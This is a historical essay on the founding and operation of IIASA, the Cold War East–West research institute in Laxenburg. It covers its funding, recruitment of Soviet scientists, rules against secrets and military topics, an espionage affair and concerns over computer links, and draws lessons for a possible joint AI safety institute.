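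The Soviet Union's one-third share surprised the Americans, who, Raiffa said, never expected Moscow to match their contribution, let alone in convertible currency. Roubles were of little use for paying rent and salaries in Austria, although the annex to the Charter made some allowance for payments in local currencies. Rindzevičiūtė points out that the Soviet Union did not pay as much as the United States in any other major international organisation, and usually paid about half as much. This is some of the best evidence that Soviet leaders took the institute seriously, or at least wanted to be seen there as equals.

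Sources differ on how much each superpower paid. In 1992, Raiffa remembered $2 million a year, but documents from the time of the negotiations point to $1 million. Papers from 1970 give the $3 million total, and early in 1971 Rogers told Nixon that the National Science Foundation had put $1 million into its next budget as the American share of the initial funding. Rindzevičiūtė also gives about $1 million a year for each superpower. By 1982 the Soviet dues were $1.92 million, so Raiffa was probably remembering a later figure.

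He also said that the founders made a "terrible error" in thinking that they could easily raise the dues once the institute had proved itself. If the dues began at $1 million, they nearly doubled in ten years, but American consumer prices more than doubled over the same period, so they bought less in 1982 than at the start.

Austria paid more than it had planned. According to Raiffa, it was not supposed to pay dues for its first three years. It had also promised the Director an apartment in the old palace at Laxenburg, but then discovered the Ministry of Education controlled the building. The government offered tennis courts, a swimming pool and a sauna instead, but withdrew that offer too after the Austrian universities asked why they were not getting any. It was so embarrassed that it paid the three years' dues.

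Each superpower supplied about a third of the money but had only one vote in twelve, so it could do far more damage by not paying than by voting no. The Charter's voting rule did not protect against non-payment, as the institute found out in the 1980s. A smaller danger was that a rich member would decide what the institute studied by offering money for its favourite project. Raiffa recalled a general feeling that such funding should not exceed a quarter of the budget.

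### Cheques and publications

The Council began by transferring about $200,000 to Raiffa's personal bank account in Boston and letting him hire people and write cheques. To reassure Moscow, Letov, his Soviet deputy, had to countersign every cheque. But Raiffa was in Massachusetts and Letov was often in Moscow, so it could take three weeks to get a cheque for $50, if it came at all, and the institute could hardly buy anything.

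Bundy, who was still president of the Ford Foundation, helped Raiffa find a way around this. The foundation gave Raiffa a discretionary fund of $300,000, a tenth of the institute's planned yearly budget. He spent from it without asking anyone, then told the Council what he had bought and asked whether it approved. If it did, which McDonald reports was always the case, the Council refilled the fund from the institute's own money. Raiffa also used the fund to build tennis courts in the palace park, which more or less secured land that the institute was not sure of keeping.

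The Council lost little by this arrangement, since it still decided whether to pay for each purchase with the members' money. If it had refused, the Ford Foundation would have borne the loss. The Soviets gave up Letov's power to hold up a purchase and accepted a review afterwards. But the arrangement depended on a wealthy American foundation whose president had negotiated the institute's creation, and few new organisations have such a backer.

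Several advisers told Raiffa to hire experienced administrators. He instead chose young people with little experience because he thought they would create less bureaucracy than international officials. Twenty years later, he said he would not change a single appointment.

The Eastern members and Japan wanted every national organisation to approve the institute's publications in advance, so the dispute was not purely between the blocs. Advance approval could have caused even longer delays, because each publication would have had to wait for the slowest or most nervous of the twelve members. The negotiators agreed instead that each publication would carry a note describing it as the independent view of its author. A member could then tell its government that it had endorsed nothing, and the researchers did not have to wait. Even Raiffa's 1974 paper to his own Council states on its title page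 that the views are the author's and not necessarily IIASA's.

### Members with little influence at home

Raiffa and Levien, the first two Directors, were fairly pleased with how things went in Laxenburg but disappointed in the member organisations. Raiffa had hoped that each would find a way to spread the institute's research in its own country. McDonald writes that a Director would have wanted each member to have a real interest in the research, influence with its government and scientists, and a steady budget for promoting the institute. Some members made progress, but as a group they fell far short of this.

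Most of the institute's members did not control the money. Another body, often a finance ministry, usually supplied it, wanted to see benefits at home, and was often less interested in scientific progress. Austria, Hungary, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands joined between 1973 and 1977, bringing the membership to 17. These newcomers generally had even less influence at home than the established academies. McDonald counts 34 organisations, including both members and funders, that believed they had authority over the institute.

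The established academies did not always care for systems analysis. Once Zuckerman was no longer involved, Britain's Royal Society gave little support to work by mixed international teams on practical problems, and it regularly complained that IIASA published too little in the specialist journals its members favoured. McDonald treats this as a poor fit between the society and the institute, but the society may also have had a fair point about the quality of the work.

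The negotiators had paid little attention to what the members would do after the signing because, McDonald explains, they had been doing the members' job themselves. Each had pressed his country's interests on the others, worked out compromises and then defended the project at home. Bundy could telephone Kissinger, and Zuckerman advised a prime minister. An academy's representative on the Council seldom had such access. Raiffa said that the institute found it harder to raise more money once its creators had lost power and other groups had come in. Gvishiani, who kept his government post in Moscow, was an exception.

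The institute's nongovernmental form probably made this worse. Its members had to be formally outside government, whether or not they had much interest in systems analysis or influence over a budget. The Director and his research leaders often had to find extra money and publicise the results themselves. In 1979 Levien, with help from Gvishiani, started a programme in which American companies gave tax-free money to the National Academy of Sciences for work at IIASA that interested industry.

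McDonald advises anyone planning a similar institute to build stronger support in each country from the start, and to look more to industry and philanthropists. Some countries have since partly closed the gap between who decides and who pays. According to IIASA, its member organisations now include government agencies that fund research, so in those countries the body with a seat on the Council also has its own research budget.

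## Recruiting and working across the divide

McDonald calls recruiting the Director's most important task. The Charter left hiring to the Director, but Raiffa had much more freedom in the West than in the East. He could approach an American professor himself, but to get a Soviet scientist he had to go through the State Committee for Science and Technology and the Academy of Sciences, which decided who could go.

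### Famous names first

American recruiting began before the institute existed. The negotiators consulted leading researchers about the programme partly because they hoped to hire them later. Once he was Director, Raiffa used each acceptance to win the next. Rindzevičiūtė quotes his account of recruiting three of the best-known researchers. The economist Tjalling Koopmans agreed to come because George Dantzig had promised to. Dantzig, who had devised the standard method for finding the best plan under many constraints, wanted to work with the energy economist Alan Manne. Manne wanted to ski in the Alps and would come if Koopmans was there.

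All three worked on a project led by the ecologist C. S. Holling, which modelled how an insect pest, the spruce budworm, spreads through Canadian forests. Holling later stressed that the project could not have succeeded without the students and younger colleagues, some of their best, whom he, Dantzig and others had brought. Wolf Häfele, the West German deputy director, led the work on energy.

Pay was a harder problem. The members agreed on a single salary scale, set at the levels of France, Italy and West Germany. It was higher than British salaries, which helped Raiffa hire from Britain's strong operations research community. But it was lower than American ones, so the National Science Foundation topped up the salaries of selected Americans. West Germany and Japan had similar schemes. Raiffa thought the single scale was right but "tough to administer". At the institute's first general conference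 (IIASA 1976), he joked that questions about quotas and budgets were easy, and that the really tough ones were whether a scientist from one country should earn more than a scientist from another and who should get the office with the view.

Some people accepted lower pay to work at the institute. In the 1980s, when it was short of funds, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz chose it over Berkeley and took a large pay cut. McDonald thinks the research was always the main attraction, and that some recruits also liked the idea of helping to save the planet.

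### Lists from Moscow

According to Raiffa, Gvishiani liked the idea of leaving the choice of scientists to the Director but was constrained at home, and finding a compromise took about six months of intense debate. The Soviets would submit a long list of names, and Raiffa would choose from it. If he wanted nobody on the list, they would extend it. (In McDonald's version, they could extend it if they chose.) Raiffa could therefore keep out people he thought unsuitable, but he could not insist on the people he wanted. His refusals still gave him some leverage, because Moscow hoped to learn from the West and needed scientists at the institute to do so.

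The early results were poor. Rindzevičiūtė found constant complaints in the archives that the Soviet Union was sending badly qualified scholars. The lists of candidates moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and officials changed them to satisfy competing interests in the research institutes and the State Committee. This was a particular problem for Raiffa, who believed that trying to control scientists' output would damage morale and that the best safeguard was to choose the right people. In conversations with Gvishiani, for example on walks in the woods, he began mentioning the people he wanted. Gvishiani never said yes or no, but some of the names later appeared on the official lists.

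By the end of Raiffa's term in 1975 the restricted list was gone, and he and then Levien asked for particular people. McDonald explains that former staff could now suggest and assess candidates, and that members had learned that unqualified people did not last and brought little back. Heads of research institutes were still reluctant to part with their best scientists, so Levien invited these directors to Laxenburg to show them that their institutes could gain invitations, travel and contacts in return.

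This problem was only partly solved, although McDonald makes it sound fully solved. In the early 1980s the institute's leaders were still complaining that too many Soviet scientists were narrow specialists who could not contribute fully to interdisciplinary projects, and that many spoke poor English. Moscow did send some of its best people, including Leonid Kantorovich, an early Soviet fellow who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with Koopmans. Asking for people by name probably did more to bring in scientists already known in the West than to raise the general standard.

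Soviet scientists had little say in their recruitment. One told Rindzevičiūtė that he knew of IIASA in the 1970s from its publications and conferences but never thought of applying. Then the State Committee "summoned" him to work on IIASA's environmental research. The Dutch also recruited centrally, by sending calls for particular kinds of expert to suitable institutes, but the Soviet process was much harder to understand or predict.

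### One or two years at a time

Some of the institute's planners wanted a permanent staff. Raiffa doubted that he could get good Westerners to take permanent posts, and he would have had to match each with a permanent appointment from the East. He also could not tell in advance which Eastern candidates would work out, especially in such a new field. He therefore put every researcher on a fixed-term contract, normally for one or two years and occasionally for four or five. The Soviets pressed for a minimum of two years, but Gvishiani accepted a shorter minimum after what McDonald calls "disastrous results" in several Soviet cases.

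Because these contracts lasted only a year or two, the institute could let a bad appointment expire without having to dismiss a superpower's nominee. The turnover also produced more former staff who could recommend others, but a long project could lose much of its first team before it finished.

The staff grew quickly. Raiffa recalled that at the signing in London, Zuckerman predicted that no scientists would start work in Laxenburg before 1975. *The Human Settlements and Services Area* (Rogers 1978) reports that more than 20 had come by October 1973 and that there were 70 by the autumn of 1975. *Applying Systems Analysis in an International Setting* (Levien 1976) gives "over 60" for November 1975. Rindzevičiūtė gives a staff of 50 in 1974 and 100 in 1980, in addition to the many scholars from more than 20 countries on short contracts. The three sources may not have counted the same people,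 but they agree that the institute stayed small.

It is hard to judge the balance between countries from these totals. IIASA reported that 25 scholars from 15 countries spent at least a month in one of its research areas in 1981, so no country can have dominated that area by much. People from both sides also led research. Letov, the Soviet deputy director, was the first leader of the water resources project. Dimitri Venedictov, a Soviet deputy health minister, led the biomedical project while keeping his job in Moscow, and a deputy ran it day to day in Laxenburg.

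Irving Lefkowitz, an American who led the work on industrial systems, remembered that Raiffa wanted every project to include scientists from East and West. But Rogers writes that by 1975 the institute had too few people for its eleven projects, which were too isolated from one another to benefit from its international character. Levien combined them into two large programmes, on energy and on food, and four areas of specialists who contributed to both.

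### Life in Laxenburg

Nearly everyone Rindzevičiūtė interviewed spoke of the "IIASA family". She thinks the phrase helped to justify working informally when the official rules did not work. Raiffa deliberately cultivated this atmosphere. He and his wife often had the administrative staff to dinner at their apartment in Vienna. Researchers could bring their families, and a Ford Foundation grant paid for an annex to the American International School for their children. Levien recalled in a tribute (IIASA, 2016) that Raiffa won over his mixed staff mostly through chance conversations in the hallway.

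The informality had limits, since Raiffa worried about what the Soviets would think of the younger Americans. One doctoral student drove a Porsche and had turned down a post at MIT because it interfered with his holiday plans. Raiffa made him buy a sports jacket. He also made his assistant, Alan McDonald, cut off his ponytail. McDonald later wrote the history of the institute's founding.

The computers were so slow that researchers from both sides spent whole nights drinking beer and waiting for results. One of them told Rindzevičiūtė that this did a lot for personal contact. On Fridays in the 1980s they played softball in the palace park. An Austrian scientist's first day in 1976 fell on the celebration of the October Revolution, and for one Fourth of July party somebody brought in a live elephant as the symbol of the Republican Party. Much of this ended after 1984 under Thomas Lee, a Director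 from General Electric, who banned alcohol and the overnight computer sessions and stood at the gate to scold people who came late.

Working together also brought out disagreements. A West German criticised a Russian mathematician's planning model because it assumed a single decision-maker, whereas a democracy has many. The Russian replied that rational people would choose his model anyway. When the German said that people were often irrational, the Russian answered that he "did not model for fools". They were arguing about politics as much as mathematics. Even so, a researcher on the energy project thought the barriers between disciplines were harder to overcome than those between East and West.

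People were more careful when the subject was openly political. A Polish scientist avoided discussing the martial law his government imposed in 1981, and Russian colleagues advised him never to speak about it. Westerners chose their topics carefully, even when drinking heavily at Russian colleagues' homes, to avoid getting their hosts into trouble.

Western staff also travelled east. One workshop in Kiev began with cognac at ten in the morning, and by the end some of the Western guests had to be carried to their plane. A scientist who attended another joint event in the Soviet Union remembered endless abstract talks without any data. Others told Rindzevičiūtė that such visits built a good deal of trust between individuals, so the socialising may have been more useful than the talks.

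### What Soviet scientists gained and risked

A post at IIASA gave Soviet researchers prestige and a chance to live in Western Europe and do more ambitious work. The atmosphere was not always new to those from elite institutes. One mathematician told Rindzevičiūtė that it was much like his institute in Moscow, where professors and junior scientists also dealt with one another informally. Researchers from such institutes most valued the library and the photocopier, where one could always find a visiting Soviet scholar.

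Soviet scientists at the institute could also meet people who would not visit their country. The American social scientist Herbert Simon was strongly anti-Soviet and refused to go to the Soviet Union, but he gave talks in Laxenburg in April 1979. The scientists could travel in the West too. Nikita Moiseev, who directed research at the Academy of Sciences' computer centre, spent a Christmas holiday driving across the Alps to Liechtenstein. He had no visa, but the border guards let him turn his car round on the other side so that he could say he had been there. Rindzevičiūtė suspects that such freedoms made Soviet scientists more loyal to their government, because a stay in the West was a reward for good service. If so, the institute helped the regime in a way that Johnson's advisers had not intended.

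Soviet scientists did not keep all their pay. One from Akademgorodok, the science town in Siberia, had to give about half his salary to the Soviet embassy every month, and found it humiliating that he could not live as his Western colleagues did. Another gave up about 70 percent of a salary of roughly $5,000. The Polish Academy of Sciences also took as much as 70 percent. Rindzevičiūtė explains the Soviet practice as an informal way of recovering part of the dues, which Moscow paid in full and in hard currency. Western colleagues noticed that the Soviets almost never joined them skiing or at restaurants. In 1976 Gvishiani had told the institute's conference in Vienna that all the scientists enjoyed equal working conditions, although their take-home pay was unequal.

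McDonald is more positive, writing that an IIASA salary brought Easterners more money, amenities and freedom. He based this on interviews with Gvishiani and his former assistant Bykov, who had helped to run the arrangement. Rindzevičiūtė spoke to scientists who had lived under it, and they still regarded the payments and surveillance as a minor inconvenience compared with the chance to be at IIASA. McDonald may therefore be right that most were better off.

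The surveillance affected how people lived. The scientist from Akademgorodok remembered being followed when he visited colleagues in Vienna. Another had been happy to invite foreigners to his rented apartment, but in 1985 he moved into a new compound for Soviet citizens, where he believed his rooms were bugged and turned up the radio when he had guests. Rindzevičiūtė found no case in which the Soviet authorities reprimanded a scientist for his views or social life in Vienna. That may mean the authorities were tolerant, or only that the scientists were careful.

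Eastern governments' greatest fear was that their scientists would not come back. McDonald writes that this made recruiting difficult in some countries, such as Czechoslovakia. Several Easterners approached Raiffa about defecting, and he discouraged them all. He also took care that no Soviet scientist overstayed. McDonald thinks defections would probably have stopped the institute "dead in its tracks". That seems right, since Moscow could have stopped sending people. But Raiffa's efforts meant that an American Director was helping to make sure Soviet scientists went home, even though Washington hoped the institute would loosen the Soviet system.

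### Summer students and lasting partnerships

In 1977 Levien started the Young Scientists Summer Program, which brought ten young researchers to Laxenburg. He wanted them to experience international and interdisciplinary work early in their careers, and he hoped to recruit some of them later. Vasko, the Czechoslovak signatory of the Charter, was the program's dean in its early years. McDonald calls the program the institute's one substantial success in training during its first decade. The Eastern Europeans had wanted much more training, and Raiffa later regretted neglecting it.

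The programme had grown to more than 50 participants a year by the late 1990s and has stayed at about that size. Participants are doctoral students who spend three months on their own projects alongside the institute's scientists. The 2026 programme had 52 participants, who lived or studied in 15 countries, according to IIASA (2026). These countries included the United States and China, but not Russia.

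Some of the best partnerships between East and West were unplanned. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, came to the institute to work on different projects and met there in 1981. They began to model populations made up of groups whose differences aren't visible in the usual statistics.

Suppose a town has 1,000 old people. Half are frail, with a 20 percent chance of dying each year, and half are robust, with a 4 percent chance. In the first year 100 frail and 20 robust people die, or 12 percent. The second year begins with 400 frail and 480 robust people, of whom about 99 die, or 11.3 percent. The death rate has fallen because frail people now make up a smaller share of the town, although nobody has become healthier. If a clinic had opened in the meantime, an analyst who treated the town as one uniform group might wrongly credit it with the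 improvement.

Vaupel and Yashin wrote at least 13 papers together at IIASA and kept collaborating long after they left, so a one- or two-year contract could start a lasting partnership.

The American economist Brian Arthur, who was at the institute from 1977 to 1982, depended even more directly on colleagues from the East. He noticed that the staff tended to buy either Volkswagens or Fiats, and wondered whether they were copying one another. If each buyer is a little more likely to choose the car that is already more common, a small early lead can grow until one make takes over the market, even if it is not the better car. Arthur wanted to prove this mathematically but, by his own account, found no American colleague who could help. The two Ukrainian mathematicians who shared his office, Iurii Ermolev and Iurii Kaniovskii, worked out the proof with methods developed in Kiev. Rindzevičiūtė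 points out that the result also suited Soviet ideology, since it showed that markets do not always select the best technology. The founders had hardly expected that the Soviet side would also have something to teach.

### Did the contact improve understanding?

McDonald is certain that many people from East and West came to understand each other better at the institute. He mentions lasting professional ties, friendships and several marriages. Westerners who had been there from the start told Rindzevičiūtė that people from the Soviet bloc had mainly struck them as "just normal". But McDonald notes that some people who saw the Soviet system in action decided it was even worse than they had thought.

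He found "little evidence" that what individuals learned systematically reached policymakers in any member country. This is not surprising, since the researchers avoided discussing politics with one another, stayed for a year or two, and went home to institutes and academies that often had little influence on governments. The clearest exception is a project on Soviet economic reform, which began only in 1989. A joint institute for AI safety could therefore be more confident of good working relationships between its scientists than of better relations between their governments.

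Zuckerman, who had chaired the planning, was blunter in his 1988 autobiography. He wrote that only time would tell whether the institute would help to bring about understanding between East and West, and that "so far there is little to boast about". McDonald calls this the lone dissent from his own conclusion that the institute succeeded as a bridge. The two men disagree less than that suggests, because McDonald bases his verdict mainly on how productively Eastern and Western scientists worked together through 17 years of the Cold War, while Zuckerman was writing about understanding between East and West, where McDonald's own evidence is thin. Zuckerman gave no reasons, so his opinion carries little weight by itself. But being the only dissenter does not count much against him, since most of the people McDonald interviewed had helped to create, run or rescue the institute, and McDonald had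 been Raiffa's assistant.

There is better evidence that the institute widened what Soviet scholars could discuss. The economist Nikolai Kondratieff had argued in the 1920s that capitalist economies rise and fall in waves of about 50 years, and Stalin condemned his theories. According to McDonald, Soviet scholars began discussing them publicly at an IIASA conference in 1983. IIASA records that Vasko liked to say the institute managed to "tunnel" useful ideas through ideological barriers.

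Rindzevičiūtė goes further, arguing that systems analysis depended on openness and the free circulation of data, and that the ideas and working habits it encouraged eventually deeply challenged Soviet authoritarianism. The Kondratieff conference fits this argument, but so much else was changing in the Soviet Union in the 1980s that the institute's contribution is very hard to determine.

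## Keeping military subjects, secrets and spies out

The governments could let their scientists share offices in Laxenburg because they had agreed that the institute would study peaceful problems and avoid strategic ones. The negotiators settled this so early that McDonald warns it is easy to take for granted, though he has no doubt that the institute depended on it. Unlike a study of forest pests, a joint study of submarine detection would have required each side to reveal what it knew and to trust what the other revealed.

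According to Rindzevičiūtė, the institute's house rules also excluded classified data, and it did no confidential research, so a spy on the staff would have found nothing secret to steal. McDonald says this was partly meant to make the institute unattractive to intelligence agencies. The Director's control of hiring served the same purpose, since governments had more say over appointments at other international agencies in Vienna and could presumably place a spy there more easily. This safeguard was weak at first in the hiring of Soviet staff, because Raiffa had to choose from lists drawn up in Moscow.

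The rule against secrets made it harder for the institute to sell research to industry in the 1980s. Ayrault, the secretary of its Council, told the American embassy in Vienna that companies were reluctant to pay for studies they could not keep to themselves. He hoped that several firms would share the cost of a study, perhaps Volvo, Renault, Peugeot and Daimler-Benz for one on European transport. The embassy reported this to Washington in a secret cable of April 1986, now declassified and held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *(International Institute for Applied System Analysis) IIASA* folder. Most of what the embassy wrote about security also came from Ayrault.

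### Long-range problems and a refuge in methods

When the institute opened, many people doubted that researchers from both blocs could work on anything important without their governments interfering. Raiffa therefore gave the applied projects in the first research programme long-range problems, which seemed less likely to provoke a government. A forecast of how Europe might heat its homes in forty years is less likely to embarrass a minister or spoil a contract than a forecast of next winter's gas price.

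He also set up a methods group. If a government objected to a project, the institute could fall back on this group's work for a while. For example, a team that could no longer study how two countries should share a river could keep improving the equations for rivers in general.

McDonald gives no example of a project that had to fall back in this way, so the fallback may never have been necessary. It was also less neutral than it sounds, because the Soviet Union had joined largely to learn methods, and a better technique for finding the cheapest plan under many constraints helps an army move supplies just as it helps a city run buses. The founders could keep military subjects out of the programme, but they could not stop a member from using the mathematics for military purposes at home.

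### The Law of the Sea and the global models

The Council was so cautious about politics that it refused Raiffa's summer meeting in 1974. Governments were then negotiating a new law of the sea, including who could mine the deep seabed and who would share the profits. Raiffa wanted scientists and others to mix informally and explore models that might be relevant, such as models of the economics of mining manganese nodules, which are lumps of ore on the ocean floor. The Council thought this too involved with politics even though, as McDonald stresses, it was not a research project.

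Any estimate of the profits from mining seabed nodules would have helped some governments and hurt others, and several of the institute's members had a stake in the result. If a model showed that a mine would earn its owners 25 percent a year, countries without mining companies could demand a large share of the profits. If it showed 8 percent, countries with such companies could argue that any large charge would stop the mining.

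By the mid-1990s the Council strongly supported research on international negotiations about climate and population, and McDonald says people almost took this for granted. The change had begun during the Cold War. In 1986 the institute was about to start a project on how international negotiations work, funded by the Carnegie Foundation. According to the embassy, the project's plan stated that Carnegie had chosen IIASA because no other nonpolitical scientific organisation of East and West was trying to develop common approaches to international issues. Several IIASA officials admitted that the project fitted poorly with their other research, but they wanted the money. The caution of 1974 had probably helped the institute earn the reputation that attracted Carnegie's funding.

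The dispute over global models had less to do with the Cold War. A global model uses one set of linked equations to project the world's population, food, industry, raw materials and pollution decades ahead. Peccei's Club of Rome had made such models famous in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that continued growth could end in collapse. Peccei hoped that IIASA would do similar work, and many global modellers had high expectations of it. Zuckerman objected. He had disliked this kind of modelling during the negotiations and did not want the institute confused with the Club of Rome.

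They compromised by agreeing that IIASA would hold a series of conferences to review and document global models from around the world, but not work on one itself. The modellers liked having a forum, and their critics liked the documentation requirement because nobody can check a model until its builders have written down their equations and assumptions. Because the models were not IIASA's, no member had to defend one at home if it predicted disaster.

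Peccei and Zuckerman were both Westerners, so not all of the institute's limits came from rivalry between the blocs. This limit was also fairly narrow, since IIASA still built large global models of single subjects, such as energy.

### Suspected officers and an unlocked office

Over the years, people at the institute suspected several colleagues, from the West as well as the East, of working for intelligence agencies. Raiffa chose to tolerate them, which dismayed American officials. As Director, he kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He probably had little to gain from confronting anyone, since accusing a Soviet scientist could have started a quarrel with Moscow, and the replacement might have been another intelligence officer.

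McDonald thinks the suspected Soviets and East Europeans were mostly there to watch their own compatriots. That fits what Soviet scientists told Rindzevičiūtė about being followed in Vienna. American intelligence officials were more suspicious of Soviet scientists abroad. John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, said Soviet intelligence services briefed scientists before trips to the West on what to look for, and expected them to judge which Western colleagues might become agents.

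The Air & Space Forces Association's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984), a long and very hostile account of Soviet technology theft, quotes McMahon and describes a clearing house for acquired technology inside Gvishiani's own State Committee for Science and Technology. This explains why American officials found Raiffa's attitude hard to accept, although none of it was about IIASA in particular.

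Unlocked offices gave no protection against an intelligence officer who was interested in the staff. Western researchers had worked elsewhere before they came (Levien had spent fourteen years at RAND), and most went home after a year or two. An officer who got to know them might have learned things that were not in any file in Laxenburg.

McDonald reports no case of this, and exchanges between scientists do not seem to have been a major source for Soviet intelligence. Admiral B. R. Inman, giving the American intelligence agencies' view to a Senate subcommittee in May 1982, said that only a small percentage of the militarily valuable information the Soviets acquired came from direct exchanges by scientists and students. His statement is reprinted in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

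### The Belozerov affair

In 1981 the British news magazine *Now!* reported in its last issue that IIASA's Secretary, Arkady Belozerov, was involved in espionage related to North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov, a Soviet citizen responsible for the institute's external relations, denied the charge. But after talking to Levien he resigned at once and returned to the Soviet Union, on the grounds that even an allegation could damage the institute.

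McDonald treats the report as an allegation, but there was probably more behind it. In November 1981 Mosey, in *Spy who outwitted — and outdrank — the K.G.B*, told the story of Svein Erling Haugan, a right-wing Norwegian politician who ran an oil magazine. A Soviet diplomat tried to recruit him in 1974, and he became a double agent for Norwegian counter-intelligence, which gave him a jacket with a tape recorder sewn into it. (Haugan had asked for a whole suit, but the budget would not stretch to one.)

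Norway expelled Haugan's Soviet handler in 1977, and their meetings moved to Vienna. In 1979 a higher-ranking KGB man, whom Mosey calls Arkadij Beloserov, took over. According to the jacket, he suggested that Haugan work for the KGB in the United States. Mosey does not mention IIASA, but the name, the city, the dates and the interest in oil match, so Beloserov was very likely the same man.

If so, a senior member of IIASA's staff was a KGB officer, and his post gave him a respectable reason to live in Vienna. The rule against secrets could not have stopped him, because the secrets were supposed to come from Norway. Even Norway lost little, since nearly everything Haugan handed over came from specialist publications. His first handler advised him to retype the articles so they would look like original material.

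The publicity harmed the institute more than the spying did. It reached Washington soon after Ronald Reagan became president, when American policy towards the Soviet Union was changing from bridge-building to isolation and pressure.

### A computer that Moscow wanted

Western governments also worried for years about the institute's computers. The Insider, a Russian news site, does not list Austria among the 17 members of CoCom, the embargo committee. In a confidential paper they gave Handler in 1970, the Soviets hinted that they might take part only if the institute was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. The Americans decided not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets did not pursue it.

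Even so, the institute bought an advanced American computer, a VAX 11/780, in the 1970s. Ayrault told the embassy that it was state-of-the-art at the time and the first machine in Austria to run the UNIX operating system. Soviet scientists on the staff could work beside it every day.

The Soviet Union badly wanted such machines. In late 1983 and early 1984, West German and Swedish customs officers seized several computers of a closely related model on their way there, but recovered only seven of the fifteen containers. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the system had the same configuration as several highly classified American defence systems and could simulate missile targeting.

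The Soviets could not easily take apart and copy a computer in Laxenburg, or run secret military work on it among foreign colleagues. But scientists could benefit from the computer without being in the building. Labadi and Sebestyen (1982) wrote in *The IIASA TPA/70* that outside collaborators could use the VAX, and that data files came from Moscow for processing on the institute's computers. So even if the embargo kept a machine out of Moscow, the machine could still do some of Moscow's calculations. An AI safety institute that ran its tests on restricted American chips would have the same difficulty, even if the tests were harmless.

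### Lines to both blocs

According to Monoskop, an online encyclopedia of art and media, the institute at first exchanged data with Kiev by telex. In 1977 its staff began planning a "gateway" to let computers in the two blocs communicate despite using different codes. The gateway was a Hungarian-made minicomputer in Laxenburg, later joined by a second in Budapest. It checked each user's access permissions, converted the codes and passed the data on.

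By 1982 computer lines linked IIASA to Budapest and, through Prague, to Moscow. Other lines linked it to the European Space Agency and to Radio Austria, which connected its customers to the American networks Tymnet and Telenet. Labadi and Sebestyen claimed that IIASA and its partners were the first to run international computer links for science between East and West. They described the whole network openly in a study that Control Data, an American computer company, partly paid for.

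Some organisations used IIASA only to reach computers elsewhere. A Czechoslovak office in Prague, for example, connected to the International Atomic Energy Agency's computers through the institute's gateway. IIASA allowed this only for organisations with which it had close relations, such as UN bodies and partner institutes. Hungarian academic institutes also sent their outside traffic through IIASA until 1982, when the Hungarian postal authority insisted on handling it. From July that year the Hungarian network had its own connection to Radio Austria.

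Information flowed west as well. Researchers in Laxenburg could search a large collection of scientific references in Moscow, and by 1986 the Soviets had also opened one for the social sciences. *Data Communication in the USSR* (Butrimenko and Sebestyen, 1982), another of the institute's working papers, described the Soviet Union's data networks and the procedures for using them.

But the embassy saw two dangers in the links, and Ayrault partly agreed. In developing the gateway, the institute might have let the Soviets use Western expertise to create a new technology that would benefit them. Someone could also use a terminal in Laxenburg to search American databases. Ayrault argued that the telephone bill limited the second danger. The institute had a leased line to the Soviet databases but not to the United States, and Radio Austria sent an itemised bill for all time spent on American connections.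 The management would have seen a long search on the bill and asked about it. A few short searches by someone who knew what to look for might not have attracted attention.

American databases were also easy to reach without IIASA. *Your Questions on the SWDR Describing Soviet Access to US Data Bases* (1983), by the head of the CIA's technology transfer centre, said that the size of the problem was largely unknown. Anyone could subscribe to Radio Austria, directly or through a front organisation. Lockheed's DIALOG, one of the most popular commercial services, had 19,000 subscribers in more than 60 countries. Most of the information such services sold was fairly basic and also available in print, but users could search and combine it quickly by computer. The CIA was more worried that the Soviets might break into restricted government or company databases.

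In a press article that the CIA kept on file, Bryen said CoCom, the group that coordinated Western export rules, was only beginning to discuss controls on information as opposed to hardware.

In the late 1980s von Braun, a Swedish researcher on industrial espionage, claimed in *En svensk tiger inte alltid* that the Soviets had used IIASA to enter Western databases and networks and copy valuable material. He gave no source, and added that Western experts considered the lines through Vienna too poor for copying whole databases. He named Euronet, Tymnet, Telenet and the European Space Agency's network, all of which Labadi and Sebestyen had discussed in public years before. They also wrote that the planned Euronet link was not yet working, because of a contractual dispute between Austria and the European Communities. Von Braun may have had better evidence than he printed, but he may also have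 mistaken a list of network connections for evidence of break-ins.

### Security changes in the 1980s

By 1986 the institute had become more careful. Ayrault told the embassy that it would stop developing network technology and use only what was already available. It had no plans to replace its ageing VAX, which Eastern Europeans could by then find elsewhere. It would buy personal computers instead, and a contact on CoCom's staff had told him that exporters could get licences to sell such machines to the East. When the East German member organisation asked for help getting IBM personal computers, he gave it product brochures and refused to do more. The embassy concluded that the apparent potential for illicit transfers had diminished.

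The institute also rearranged its international computer connections during the decade. In 1989 two computer security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected the institute at the request of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which was by then its American member organisation. American officials clarified which export and re-export restrictions applied to IIASA's equipment, and the institute introduced new procedures to meet their concerns.

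McDonald learned that some of these steps helped reduce worries in Washington, but he could not find out which. The Bell visit may have come too late to matter much. By February 1989 an American official could already say that the days were over when "fifty folks" from the Defense Department would turn up to argue against IIASA. The Soviet Union had begun to look less threatening, which probably did more for the institute's reputation than any change to its wiring.

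### The classified record

In the 1990s, people still disagreed about how far the Soviets had misused the institute. McDonald reports that some considered the classified American record clear proof of misuse and thought it fully justified the government's refusal to support IIASA in the 1980s. Others called the same record an embarrassment to American intelligence. He does not try to settle the matter, because he thinks the government's decisions depended on what officials believed at the time.

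The disagreement went back to 1982. That March the National Academy of Sciences told the White House that it had reviewed classified documents and still believed it should stay in IIASA. The Academy had helped to found the institute and may have been inclined to defend it. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied that the government remained concerned about "Soviet abuse of the Institute". A House committee doubted that the facts supported a security concern, but left the final judgement to the president.

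The embassy's cable, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, also counts against the more serious accusations. The diplomats were writing in secret and had no need to be tactful about the institute. They described what the Soviets might have done with the computers and the lines, but identified no technology that the Soviets had obtained. The only attempt to obtain any that they mentioned was the East German request for IBM machines. But the diplomats relied heavily on Ayrault and the Director, Thomas Lee, who both wanted American funding restored, and they may not have known everything that the intelligence agencies knew.

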